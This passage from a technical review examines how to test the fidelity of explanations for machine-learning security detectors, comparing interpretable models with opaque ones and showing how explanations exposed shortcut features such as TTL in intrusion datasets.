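Stability is the easiest test for a bad explanation to pass. A program that printed the same ten features for every alert would have an overlap of 1.0. Plain gradients had perfect stability in the comparison by Warnecke and colleagues, but they did poorly on the removal test on DAMD. For the login detector described earlier, the gradient gives fifty failed attempts a score of zero every time.

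Parameter randomisation catches explanations that depend too little on the model. The tester replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. Bhusal and colleagues give Integrated Gradients the highest result on this test, 0.994, and mark higher values as better. But they also describe the figure as the correlation between the explanations before and after randomisation. If that description is correct, 0.994 means that the explanation barely changed and Integrated Gradients failed the test.

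### A minimum set of tests

A practitioner can learn most of what matters from five tests, run on the actual detector with realistic inputs. The sample should include correct alerts, false alarms, harmless items the detector let through, and any attacks it is known to have missed. About 300 verdicts in each group, where that many exist, are enough for a useful check. For instance, if none of 300 explanations is blank, the true share of blanks is very likely below 1%.

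1. Remove the top 1, 3, 5 and 10 features and record the scores. Do the same with randomly ranked features. Then repeat both with a different replacement value, such as one typical of harmless traffic.
2. Copy the top features into harmless inputs and count how many get the original verdict.
3. Explain each input ten times with different random seeds. Record the average overlap of the top ten features and the number of blank explanations.
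4. Randomise the model's parameters, or ask the vendor to do it, and check that the explanations change.
5. Time the whole procedure, including the queries to the detector.

There are no agreed pass marks, so the organisation should set its own before it sees the results. It should also report each group of verdicts separately, since an average could hide the blank explanations for missed attacks.

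The removal and copying tests will often disagree. If removing the listed features changes the verdict but copying them into another input doesn't, the features are necessary but not sufficient, like the new domain in the phishing email. An analyst can still use the explanation to check whether the evidence is relevant, but a blocking rule built from it would be too broad. If copying the features changes the verdict but removing them doesn't, the detector probably has other evidence for the same verdict, and the tester should try removing related features together.

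If an explanation ranks features correctly but has high infidelity, the display should show the order and leave out the numbers. If an explanation passes the removal test but its list of features changes between runs, the method may need more altered copies, or several features may be nearly interchangeable. Analysts can add copies until the overlap between runs stops rising, then show only the features that appear in most runs. A stable explanation that does no better than random removal should be rejected. If the removal result depends on the replacement value, the explanation's fidelity remains unknown until someone tests it with more realistic inputs.

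When two methods disagree, the tester should first make sure they explain the same score with the same baseline. The tester can then compare them by removing the features that appear on only one of the two lists. If removing the features unique to LIME's list lowers the score and removing those unique to SHAP's list doesn't, LIME's list describes this verdict better. The two sets of removed features should be the same size, or the larger one has an advantage.

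When an explanation passes all of these tests but an expert still finds it absurd, the detector is most likely basing its decisions on the wrong evidence. Switching to a method that produces more sensible explanations would only hide this problem.

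## Weighing explanation fidelity against detection performance

An organisation can avoid much of this testing by choosing a model that people can read directly. The usual objection is that such models miss more attacks or raise more false alarms. How much detection performance they lose depends on the kind of input and how one measures the loss.

### The dispute over interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model, and any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If it is wrong for one input in ten, the user doesn't know which one, and so can't fully trust the explanation or the model. An interpretable model is its own explanation,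 so that explanation has perfect fidelity.

This argument works best against surrogates such as Trustee's trees, whose classifications can differ from the detector's. Feature attributions don't classify anything, and the gradient of the phishing score is an exact property of the filter, though it isn't enough to reproduce the filter. Attributions can still mislead, but usually because they omit something or people misread them.

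Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, where she finds little difference between complex and simple models after good preprocessing. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed dataset the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but the team made significant improvements by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and processing it again. Something similar could happen in security, since developers could see from a readable malware model that it had learned to recognise an app store. However, security differs from the power grid because malware authors change their behaviour to get past a model.

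The case for deep networks is strongest when the input is raw. In a table of network flows, column 12 might always hold the number of bytes returned. In program files, byte 5,000 may be an instruction in one and part of an icon in another, and inserting one byte near the start moves everything after it. A decision tree that tests byte 5,000 is therefore useless, whereas a deep network can learn to recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. Engineers can convert each file into a table for an interpretable model, as they did with the 135 features of the PDF detector, but the model can't use anything the conversion left out. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains on images, although she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models too.

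Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, make the broader claim that deep intrusion detectors outperform conventional machine learning. They cite the paper that introduced Kitsune, a deep detector, so the evidence comes from its developers. They also say that deep detectors trained without labelled attacks can flag unknown ones, but simpler anomaly detectors can do this too.

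Many network detectors don't read raw input. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that most processed network traffic is tabular, the kind of data Rudin's claim covers.

### Explainable boosting machines

On tables, the strongest widely used interpretable model is probably the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which comes from Microsoft Research. It adds up separate contributions:

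f(x) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β is a constant, each fᵢ is a lookup table for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a lookup table for a selected pair of features. To explain a verdict, the software reads one cell from each table. The phishing score from earlier, 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.5AB, has this form. Its explanation is 0.2 for the new domain, 0.1 for the login form and 0.5 for the two together, so no attribution method is needed to divide the 0.5 between them.

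An EBM can't represent evidence that depends on a combination of three or more features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models in general lose performance on data dominated by such combinations. Training can also miss a useful pair of features, because it searches for pairs only after fitting the single features. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) notes that a pair may get low priority if neither feature is informative alone.

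*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests. Krishnamoorthy found similar results on 24 real datasets in areas such as credit, marketing and health. The table gives the mean AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It also gives the number of parts a reviewer would have to inspect to check the whole model. LightGBM, like XGBoost, builds trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, and RuleFit extracts a short list of rules from such trees.

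| Model | Mean AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 tree leaves |
| EBM | 0.908 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 tree leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 rules and linear terms |

The EBM loses almost no detection performance, but few managers will read its 2,278 cells. A cell is easier to understand than a leaf because it belongs to only one or two features and software can draw each table as a curve or a grid. RuleFit is short enough to review in full and loses less than one point of AUC on these data.

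Newer opaque models have widened the gap. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on TabArena, a public collection of 51 tabular datasets, using the Elo system from chess. A tuned combination of EBMs scores 1,254, against 1,410 for LightGBM and 1,957 for the best tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many tables. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning 10 out of 11 comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so LightGBM should beat the EBMs about 71% of the time and the best foundation model should beat them about 98% of the time.

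Elo ratings are based on wins and don't show how large they are, but the same ranking also reports how far each method's error is, on average, above the best result on each dataset. Going by these averages, the EBMs' error is very roughly 4% higher than LightGBM's and 20% higher than the best foundation model's. Rudin wrote before these foundation models existed, so her claim that there is often no significant difference in performance may need revising for them.

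The performance of simpler models varies more from dataset to dataset. Across seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), the better of logistic regression (a linear model) and a decision tree scored 0.015 to 0.19 below XGBoost in F1. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. General benchmarks can therefore help an organisation choose which models to try, but it has to compare them on its own traffic or files.

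### A decision tree against ensembles on attack traffic

Tolay made such a comparison on traffic from internet-connected devices, after removing exact duplicates so that no record could appear in both training and test data. The decision tree and XGBoost had nearly the same F1 scores, 0.9854 and 0.9856, but false alarms hardly affected F1 because attacks made up about 95% of the test records. The table below applies the measured recall and false positive rates to a million flows, of which 0.1% are attacks.

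| Model | Recall | False positive rate | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 30.84% | 308,059 | 0.3% |
| Decision tree | 97.2% | 0.97% | 9,708 | 9% |
| XGBoost | 97.2% | 0.46% | 4,600 | 17% |
| Random forest | 96.9% | 0.23% | 2,267 | 30% |

The tree raises about twice as many false alarms as XGBoost and four times as many as the random forest. The test included 163,513 harmless flows, so these differences are not due to a handful of errors. Part of the gap may come from the thresholds, which stayed fixed for each model. A higher threshold could give the tree fewer false alarms but also lower recall.

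This tree isn't fully readable either. A verdict can depend on up to 20 checks in a row, and the tree's file size, about half a megabyte, suggests it has thousands of branches. An analyst can follow the path to one verdict, but a manager can't review every path. A tree small enough to review might perform worse, and Tolay didn't test one.

### How a self-explaining network works

Some designers try to keep a deep network's performance while making it produce its own explanations. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* presents XSEC, a network for tables of security features. It compares parts of the input with learned patterns called prototypes. With two classes and ten prototypes per class, it works as follows:

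1. A mask generator produces 20 masks, one per prototype. Each mask is a list of zeros and ones that selects certain features. The masks stay the same for every input after training.
2. XSEC multiplies the input x by each mask mⱼ, which keeps the selected features and sets the rest to zero.
3. An encoder, itself an ordinary neural network, turns each masked input into an embedding. In the PDF detector this is a list of 128 numbers.
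4. XSEC measures the distance dⱼ between each embedding and its prototype, then computes a similarity score, sⱼ = log((dⱼ² + 1) / (dⱼ² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A shorter distance gives a higher score.
5. A final layer combines all 20 similarity scores into a probability for each class.
6. For the explanation, XSEC takes the n prototypes of the winning class with the highest similarity scores and adds up their masks, each multiplied by its score: w = Σ sⱼmⱼ.

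Suppose XSEC uses four features to inspect the phishing email: new domain, login form, urgent wording and unknown sender. One malicious prototype has the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) and a squared distance of 0.1, and another has the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) and a squared distance of 1. With ε = 0.01 and natural logarithms, the similarity scores are 2.30 and 0.68. If n = 2, the new domain gets 2.98, the login form 2.30, the urgent wording 0.68 and the unknown sender 0.

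Training has to balance several aims besides correct verdicts. Separate penalties push mask entries towards zero or one, keep each mask short, make the masks differ from one another and bring inputs close to prototypes of their own class. When the researchers removed the penalty for similar masks, the phishing model learned masks that were all zeros, so every feature in every explanation scored zero.

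The fixed masks are useful for an auditor to review because all the explanations come from the same 20 lists of features. A feature that is on none of the lists cannot affect any verdict, provided that its mask entries are exactly zero and not just small.

But the encoder remains opaque. The explanation gives equal credit to every feature that a mask selects, even if the encoder ignores one of them. It also doesn't show how the encoder used the values, or what a prototype with 128 coordinates means. The verdict depends on all 20 similarity scores, but the explanation uses only the top few from the winning class. If an email passed mainly because it did not resemble any malicious prototype, the explanation would leave that out.

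### XSEC against its rivals

The XSEC study compared XSEC with several neural networks on five datasets. The ordinary network in this table is a standard design without prototypes. For the last two datasets, which have more than two classes, the false positive rate is an average over the classes.

| Dataset | Accuracy, XSEC | Accuracy, ordinary network | False positive rate, XSEC | False positive rate, ordinary network |
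|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 0.70% | 0.10% |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.10% | 7.10% | 3.80% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.42% | 1.10% | 0.95% |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 95.72% | 1.32% | 1.09% |
| Network attack types | 99.92% | 99.92% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

XSEC's developers describe this as a minimal compromise. That description is fair for the two network datasets, but XSEC nearly doubles the false positive rate for phishing. ProtoPNet, an older prototype network designed for images and adapted for tabular data, was more accurate than XSEC on all five datasets, so using prototypes doesn't by itself explain XSEC's loss in detection performance. However, ProtoPNet's explanations had lower fidelity than XSEC's.

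XSEC led the synthetic test on PDF malware and both network datasets. In the augmentation test, it led on network intrusion and was competitive elsewhere, but occlusion beat it on the deduction test. These rankings may partly reflect differences between the models being explained. In one case study, the researchers applied LIME and SHAP to an ordinary network. If they also did so in the fidelity tests, XSEC was tested on a different model from its rivals.

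XSEC gives the same explanation every time for the same input, but so do several cheaper methods. These are the results on the PDF data, with the time each method took to explain the whole test set:

| Method | Overlap between runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 | 0.74 |
| XSEC | 1.000 | 3.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 10.86 |
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 74.73 |
| LIME | 0.116 | 193.85 |
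| SHAP | 0.170 | 401.68 |
| LEMNA | 0.381 | 2,296.84 |

XSEC is fast because one pass through the model produces both the verdict and the explanation. On the intrusion data it took 4.59 seconds, while xNIDS took about two hours. The stability result applies only to one trained copy of the model. If a vendor retrains XSEC, it may learn different masks, and the study didn't measure how much they change.

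All five datasets are tables with 38 to 135 features. An EBM or a decision tree might do well on such data, but the study compared XSEC only with other neural networks, so it can't show whether a network was necessary.

### False alarms at a realistic base rate

On the PDF data, XSEC is only 0.9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. If an organisation scans one million PDF files, of which 0.1% are malicious, XSEC catches 986 of the 1,000 malicious files (98.6% recall) and raises 6,993 false alarms (a 0.70% false positive rate), for a precision of 12%. The ordinary network catches 998 (99.8% recall) and raises 999 false alarms (a 0.10% false positive rate), for a precision of 50%. Using XSEC for its built-in explanations therefore means about 6,000 more false alarms and 12 more missed attacks.

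However, these rates are based on very few errors. The test set contained about 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious files, so XSEC raised seven false alarms and the ordinary network raised one. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 1.4% for XSEC and from almost zero to 0.56% for the ordinary network. Precision on the million files could therefore range from 6% to 26% for XSEC and from 15% to 98% for the ordinary network. If both had the same true false positive rate, eight false alarms would still split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time.

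XSEC also performed better with 20 prototypes per class instead of ten, raising no false alarms on the test set and increasing its recall to 99.4%. Its true false positive rate could still be above zero, because a detector with a rate of 0.3% would raise no false alarms on 1,000 harmless files about one time in 20. At that rate, a million harmless files would produce about 3,000 false alarms. A buyer who wants to distinguish a rate of 0.7% from 0.1% should test at least 10,000 harmless files, which would produce about 70 and ten false alarms respectively.

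### Accuracy and fidelity within one design

XSEC and an ordinary network differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of explanation on detection performance. Varying only the number of prototypes per class within XSEC gives a cleaner comparison. On the PDF data, accuracy was 50% with three prototypes per class, 90% with five, 98.95% with ten and 99.8% with 30. As the number of prototypes rose, fidelity fell slightly on the PDF data and considerably on the two network datasets. On the phishing and Windows malware data, it was highest at ten. The researchers suggest that the network datasets have too few features to fill so many prototypes with useful patterns.

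Increasing the number of prototypes in the intrusion detector from ten to 30 would raise accuracy from 99.15% to 99.47% but make the explanations worse. A developer who reports only accuracy has an incentive to choose 30.

The researchers also increased the number of features for Windows malware from 100 to 500. Accuracy rose from 94.79% to 96.36%, but fidelity was better with fewer features. They increased the number of prototypes at the same time, so the extra features account for only part of the gain in accuracy. With 100 features, going from ten to 20 prototypes raised accuracy to 95.13%, and going to 200 features with 20 prototypes raised it to 95.62%.

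More features can also make the explanations harder to read without affecting the sparsity score. An explanation that marks 10% of the features as important highlights 10 features out of 100, but 50 out of 500.

### Proving one property of the model

Sometimes a verifier can address the main concern with a single guarantee, without understanding the whole model. For instance, the simplest way to guarantee that a file's timestamp never changes the verdict is to train the model without timestamps.

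Tolay measured how removing a feature in this way affects detection performance. XGBoost's own importance measure assigned most of the weight to a feature named Number. After Tolay removed Number and retrained the model, F1 fell by only 0.00002. The decision tree's false positive rate fell from 0.97% to 0.82%. Other features evidently carried much the same information. The guarantee is therefore narrow, because an attacker who changes the behaviour that Number measures may also change the features that replaced it.

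Another useful property is monotonicity, which means that increasing a certain feature never lowers the score. It can stop an attacker from evading the model by adding harmless-looking material to a malicious file. To prove that a linear model has this property, it is enough to check that the feature's weight isn't negative. For an EBM, it is enough to check that, in every table containing the feature, the values never fall as the feature increases. Larger models need a separate program that searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the developer corrects the model and repeats the search until the program can prove that no such input exists.

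The loss in detection performance depends on how much useful evidence the rule excludes. Suppose the phishing filter subtracts 0.5 from an email's score if it contains the company's standard footer. An attacker who copies the footer can lower a score of 0.9 to 0.4, below the blocking threshold of 0.5. The developer can prevent this by requiring that adding a footer never lowers the score. But if 200 legitimate messages a day pass only because of their footer, the filter will now block them. On a million messages a day, the false positive rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points, but someone has to release 200 more emails every day. The developer can measure the actual loss by training the model with and without the rule and comparing both versions on the same recent messages.

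### Time and computing power

Explanations take computing time, which may be scarce on a small device at the edge of a network. In Tolay's study, the random forest had the fewest false alarms, but its TreeSHAP explanations were by far the slowest, at about 140 milliseconds each, compared with 1.1 milliseconds for the decision tree. Someone who only needs to know which conditions the decision tree checked can read its path, which takes almost no computing time.

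All these times come from a PC with a ten-core processor and 32 GB of memory, so they give little indication of how long the same work would take on a camera or home router. On a device 20 times slower, one random-forest explanation would take almost three seconds. The random forest also has a 22.5 MB file, 25 times the size of XGBoost's.

Different models did best on speed and on stability. Tolay tested stability by changing inputs slightly without changing the verdict, then comparing the five most important features before and after. Typically, four of the five stayed the same for XGBoost, and all five did for the random forest and the decision tree.

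Explaining only some verdicts saves time, but explaining only the alerts leaves every missed attack unexplained. Explaining only uncertain verdicts, those with an attack probability between 0.4 and 0.6, saved over 99.5% of the work but covered almost no attacks. The model classified many of the missed attacks as harmless with high confidence.

Tolay therefore also explained harmless verdicts when the predicted attack probability was above a very low threshold, 0.65% for XGBoost, chosen to cover about 95% of missed attacks. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows, this saved 23% of the work for XGBoost. On the original test set, where nearly everything was an attack, it saved less than 3%.

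Real networks carry mostly harmless traffic, so the saving there depends mainly on how many harmless flows the policy explains. With XGBoost, it explained 76.5% of the balanced test set, including 99.9% of the attacks, so it must have explained about 53% of the harmless flows. If 0.1% of flows are attacks, the policy would therefore avoid about 47% of explanations. For an hour of traffic at 50,000 flows an hour, the random forest would still need over an hour of computing under this policy, while XGBoost would need about eight seconds. Explaining only alerts would take the random forest about 23 seconds. A better compromise for a slow model may be to store the inputs and explain a missed attack once someone has discovered it.

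### Which deep detectors are easier to explain

Some deep detectors are easier than others to imitate with a readable tree. Kumar and Thing applied Trustee to four deep intrusion detectors, using two sets of traffic. One contained an attack by Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices, and the other, CICIDS-2017, contained several kinds of attack. Fidelity in the table is R², so a tree scores 0 if it does no better than always predicting the detector's average output. The pruned trees keep ten branches.

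| Detector | Mirai, full tree | Mirai, pruned | CICIDS-2017, full tree | CICIDS-2017, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.843 | 0.919 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| HELAD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | 0.000 | −0.956 | −0.018 |

Kitsune is the easiest to explain, although its fidelity here is well below the 0.99 that Jacobs and colleagues reported. ENIDrift's full tree for Mirai has only five nodes, but an analyst can learn nothing about the traffic from it. ENIDrift turns each packet into a list of 200 numbers that have no individual meaning, and the tree tests numbers 44 and 9.

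Kumar and Thing attribute the differences mainly to architecture and recommend simpler networks built from conventional parts. This is plausible for HorusEye, which uses an unusual autoencoder designed to run quickly and raise fewer false alarms. But four detectors are too few to establish the cause, and the researchers had to modify most of them before Trustee could run. Those modifications might explain why HELAD's fidelity was exactly zero in all four tests.

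HorusEye also shows why other explanation measures can't replace fidelity. Its tree was perfectly stable over three runs and agreed with SHAP more than any other detector's tree did, yet it predicted HorusEye's output worse than a constant would.

To choose a detector, Kumar and Thing suggest a weighted score:

S = α × F1 + (1 − α) × fidelity

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much detection counts relative to explanation. With α = 0.5, a detector with an F1 of 0.95 and a fidelity of 0.72 scores 0.835. One with an F1 of 0.85 and a fidelity of 0.92 ranks higher, at 0.885, even though its detection is much worse. But good explanations don't make up for missed attacks, and F1 can hide false alarms, as it did in Tolay's data. Separate thresholds for recall, false alarms and fidelity are safer than a single score.

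### Choosing a model

An organisation can decide in this order:

1. Set limits before training anything. If analysts can check 500 alerts a day and the control inspects a million items, the false positive rate has to stay below 0.05%, whatever the model. Set a minimum recall as well.
2. Train an interpretable model and the best available opaque one on the same data. For tables, try an EBM and a short list of rules. Test both on later data, with each model's threshold set to produce the same number of false alarms, and compare recall. To measure a rate near 0.05% with about 30 errors, the test needs 60,000 harmless items.
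3. If the interpretable model meets the limits, choose it, even if the opaque one does slightly better. Its reasons need no fidelity tests, and people can correct it when they find a bad feature.
4. If it catches enough attacks but raises too many false alarms, put an opaque model behind it.
5. If it misses too many attacks, or if the input is raw and nobody can extract useful features, choose the opaque model. Its explanations then have to pass the fidelity tests. If they fail, try a design that is easier to explain, such as a self-explaining network, and test that too.

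The combination in step 4 resembles the full HorusEye system, whose first stage uses simple rules to let ordinary traffic through and sends only suspicious traffic to the autoencoder. Kumar and Thing tested the autoencoder on its own.

Tolay's results suggest that, with a base rate of 0.1%, the decision tree in such a combination would flag about 10,700 of a million flows and clear the rest, so people could read the reason for almost 99% of the decisions directly. If the random forest then judged only the flagged flows, explaining all its verdicts would take about 25 minutes instead of 39 hours.

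The control would raise at most 2,267 false alarms, the number the random forest raises on its own, and fewer if the two models make different mistakes. Recall would be between 94% and 97%, because both models have to flag an attack for the control to catch it. Attacks that the tree misses never reach the second model, so the tree's threshold should be low enough to forward anything doubtful, even if the second model then has more cases to check.

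## Finding detectors that rely on flaws in their training data

The error rates used to choose between models usually come from test data with the same flaws as the training data, so a detector that relies on a shortcut can still score almost perfectly. Since Arp and colleagues found unrepresentative data in most of the security papers they reviewed, an auditor should assume that a new detector has learned at least one shortcut and try to find it.

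Explanations help with the search, but they are only part of the procedure:

1. Explain several hundred verdicts, including items that the detector let through, and count how often each feature ranks near the top. If possible, also extract a tree with Trustee or a similar program and read its top branches.
2. Ask someone who knows the attack how it could produce each of these features. The expert should write down what to expect before seeing the list, because people can find a reason for almost anything afterwards.
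3. For each feature without a good answer, find out which machines, programs and dates produced the attacks in the data, and which produced the harmless items.
4. Collect new data in which the feature varies in the same way for both classes. If that is impossible, delete the feature.
5. Retrain the detector and repeat the first three steps, since it may have switched to another shortcut.
6. Test it on data from a source that played no part in the earlier steps.

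### Three rounds with netUnicorn

Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, applied such a procedure to a detector of brute-force attacks, which try many common passwords on a login service. Their data-collection platform, netUnicorn, runs a researcher's short script, which assigns tasks to machines on a real network. They used more than 40 small computers spread around the campus of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some logged in with correct passwords, while others attacked with a tool called Patator. The researchers described each connection by 84 features and trained four models. To get data from outside the campus network, they also ran the experiment on machines in three commercial clouds.

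The table shows each model's F1 score on the cloud data, with its score on the campus data in brackets.

| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 0.56 (1.00) | 0.62 (0.97) | 0.94 (0.88) |
| Gradient boosting | 0.61 (1.00) | 0.61 (1.00) | 0.92 (0.92) |
| Random forest | 0.58 (1.00) | 0.69 (1.00) | 0.93 (0.97) |
| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 0.66 (1.00) | 0.78 (0.97) | 0.95 (0.92) |

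All four models performed perfectly on the first campus dataset and poorly in the clouds. Trustee's trees had the same top branch for every model, which checked whether the time to live (TTL) was at most 63. TTL is a counter in each packet. The sender's operating system sets it to a fixed value and every router on the way lowers it by one, so the value on arrival depends on the sender's software and distance, not on passwords. The researchers found that the campus network's flat structure gave almost all the harmless machines the same TTL. The models had learned to treat any other value as an attack, which is why most of their errors in the clouds were false alarms.

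For the second dataset, the researchers used a more varied mix of machines for both kinds of traffic. This barely helped, because the models switched to another feature, the initial window size in the server's reply, which is how much data the server is ready to receive. The window may shrink when an attack overloads the server, so this feature is harder to dismiss than TTL. But the researchers judged it to be a shortcut too, because they expected it to have only a weak connection with attacks and the models were still failing in the clouds.

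They then made Patator open a separate connection for each password, which slowed it down, and had the harmless machines perform more, and more varied, tasks. On this third dataset, the trees relied on the average size of the data segments sent to the server and on how much packet lengths varied. These features make sense, since a program that repeats the same login request sends very similar packets. Scores in the clouds rose to between 0.92 and 0.95, while scores on campus fell. The first dataset still had the highest campus scores, so comparing the datasets on those scores alone would have favoured it.

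The two changes took only about 30 extra lines of script. An organisation without such a platform might prefer to delete the suspicious feature, which the researchers also tested. With TTL deleted from the first dataset, scores in the clouds were 0.55 to 0.87. With the window size deleted from the second, the perceptron scored 0.91 and TabNet 0.89, but gradient boosting scored only 0.58 and the random forest 0.63. Beltiukov and colleagues conclude that all such methods perform poorly compared with using new data. That is clearly true for the two tree-based models, but for the perceptron the difference was only 0.03.

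The clouds were a different network, but the same team ran the same kind of attack there. When they used another password-guessing tool, Hydra, F1 fell to about 0.85, mainly because the models missed more attacks. A detector without obvious shortcuts can therefore still depend on traffic patterns specific to one tool. Training on traffic from both tools raised F1 to between 0.91 and 0.96.

### Why LIME and SHAP did not settle the matter

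The researchers also applied LIME and SHAP to 100 randomly chosen connections from the first round, and TTL ranked first in all of them. They call this result "necessary but not sufficient" for deciding that the models had learned a shortcut.

One reason, as with the lists for Android malware, is that ranking a feature first does not show how much the others matter. A list of scores also leaves out the rule the detector applies. The auditor sees that TTL counted towards "attack" in one connection and "harmless" in another, and has to work out from many examples that a single threshold separates them. Trustee's trees showed that threshold directly, and showed that the detector relied almost entirely on it.

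But a tree can mislead too, because it only has to match the model on the data at hand. The evidence for a shortcut became convincing when the layout of the campus network explained how the shortcut arose and the models failed in the clouds exactly as models relying on it would. LIME and SHAP would have been enough to start that investigation, and in the second round they also pointed to the window size.

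### Flaws in published detectors

Jacobs and colleagues had already found similar problems in other researchers' detectors. The table gives four of their cases.

| Detector | Apparent basis of its verdicts | Origin in the data | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN detector | Bytes near the start of each recording | Most VPN recordings lacked a header that the others had | F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.398 after the researchers altered the first 128 bytes |
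| Random forest, on Heartbleed | Connections that stayed open | The attacker never closed them between requests | Missed all 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection |
| nPrintML, an intrusion detector | TTL and other header bits | Attacks came from outside the network and harmless traffic from inside | Average F1 of 0.282 on real campus traffic |
| Kitsune, on the Mirai attack | Number of packets | The attack was far heavier than normal traffic | Scores fell into the normal range when the attack slowed down |

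In the VPN data, the missing header shifted every byte after it. Byte 49 held the protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a network card's address in the others. The detector could therefore tell the two groups apart without learning anything about VPNs. Altering the three bytes in the extracted tree had not changed the score, but altering longer stretches also removed other bytes the detector could use, and the score dropped.

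In the Heartbleed case, an auditor who stopped at the first sensible rule would have approved a flawed detector. The tree's rule about very large packets from the server fits how the attack works, and it should have caught the researchers' new attacks, which had packets of about the same size. The forest caught none of them. A second feature, the total time between the server's packets, had separated Heartbleed almost as well in the original data, and the new attacks changed it by closing the connection. This feature appeared in Trustee's output only after the researchers removed packet size and extracted another tree.

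nPrintML turns every bit of the packet headers into a feature, 4,480 in all. Most attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which starts TTL at 64, and the flood attacks came from Windows, which starts it at 128, so two bits of the TTL field were enough to pick out the floods. Deleting the TTL bits did not help. The researchers deleted one prominent field after another until only the optional part of the TCP header was left, and the retrained model still reached an F1 of 0.990 on the original dataset.

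On about 12 hours of real campus traffic, nPrintML detected none of the 1,344 flows from denial-of-service attempts and only 14% of the port scans. It had learned to identify port scans by the lack of a second packet, but most real scanners sent one to avoid triggering a defence. The labels came from Suricata's alerts and surely contain some mistakes, but almost certainly too few to explain why it missed every denial-of-service flow.

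Kitsune's reliance on packet counts is a milder fault. A flood of packets really is a sign of an attack, so deleting the feature would make no sense. The fault arises because the recording contains only a high-volume version of Mirai, and the remedy is to add lower-volume ones. Jacobs and colleagues say their result doesn't show that Kitsune is unfit for detecting other attacks.

Warnecke and colleagues looked for such flaws in the four detectors on which they compared explanation methods, using feature scores instead of trees. Drebin+ judged several harmless Android apps safe largely because of three features: the touchscreen, the launcher entry that lets users start the app, and permission to use the internet. All three are common in malware too, so they are weak evidence that an app is safe. The features that counted towards malware, such as permission to send text messages, were much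 better evidence.

For the PDF detector Mimicus+, the strongest sign of malware was the number of JavaScript elements. JavaScript occurs in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones, and has an obvious link to attacks. Warnecke and colleagues still consider the result unsatisfying, because an attacker could hide the JavaScript or do without it. They found no security meaning in other influential features, such as the number of page boxes in US letter size. For the source-code detector VulDeePecker, the explanations highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs.

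Warnecke and colleagues write that they found such artifacts in all four systems, but they describe none in the fourth, DAMD. Instead, they report that the highlighted instructions in three malware families carry out the malicious functions, such as intercepting text messages and calls in the GoldDream family. So the published evidence supports flaws in three of the four detectors. Even in those three, an odd feature in an explanation is only grounds for suspicion. The touchscreen feature may only be offsetting other features, as READ_CONTACTS probably did in the earlier Android example, and the researchers did not retrain the detectors without the suspicious features to find out.

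These findings don't show how common such flaws are across the field. Jacobs and colleagues could only examine detectors with public code and data, and they warn that their few cases are not representative.

### XSEC and the time-to-live field

TTL also appears in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, the XSEC study. In its network intrusion data, most harmless flows have a minimum TTL of 31, while malicious flows typically have higher values. The study shows two correctly classified flows, a harmless one with a TTL of 31 and a malicious one with a TTL of 254, and XSEC ranks minimum TTL among its top three features for both. The study presents this as a success because the feature separates the classes. LIME and SHAP, applied to an ordinary network, ranked minimum TTL between 8th and 31st.

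The researchers say that TTL is a sign of attacks only in this dataset, but they should also have asked why it is one there. If the reason is how someone generated the traffic, the explanation is accurate and has exposed a defect in the detector. That would also change how we interpret the comparison with LIME and SHAP. Their lower ranks might mean that they explained the ordinary network badly, or that the ordinary network depended less on the TTL shortcut.

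XSEC's mistakes also suggest that it relies on TTL. It flagged a harmless flow with a TTL of 254 and let through a malicious flow with a TTL of 31. In both cases, the verdict follows the TTL rather than whether the flow was an attack. The second example needs correcting before anyone uses it, because the table lists that flow's TTL as 31 in one column and 0 in another. The study attributes such errors to unusual feature values, but a TTL that is unusual for harmless flows in this dataset could be normal on another network.

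Before accepting TTL as evidence, an auditor would have to check several things:

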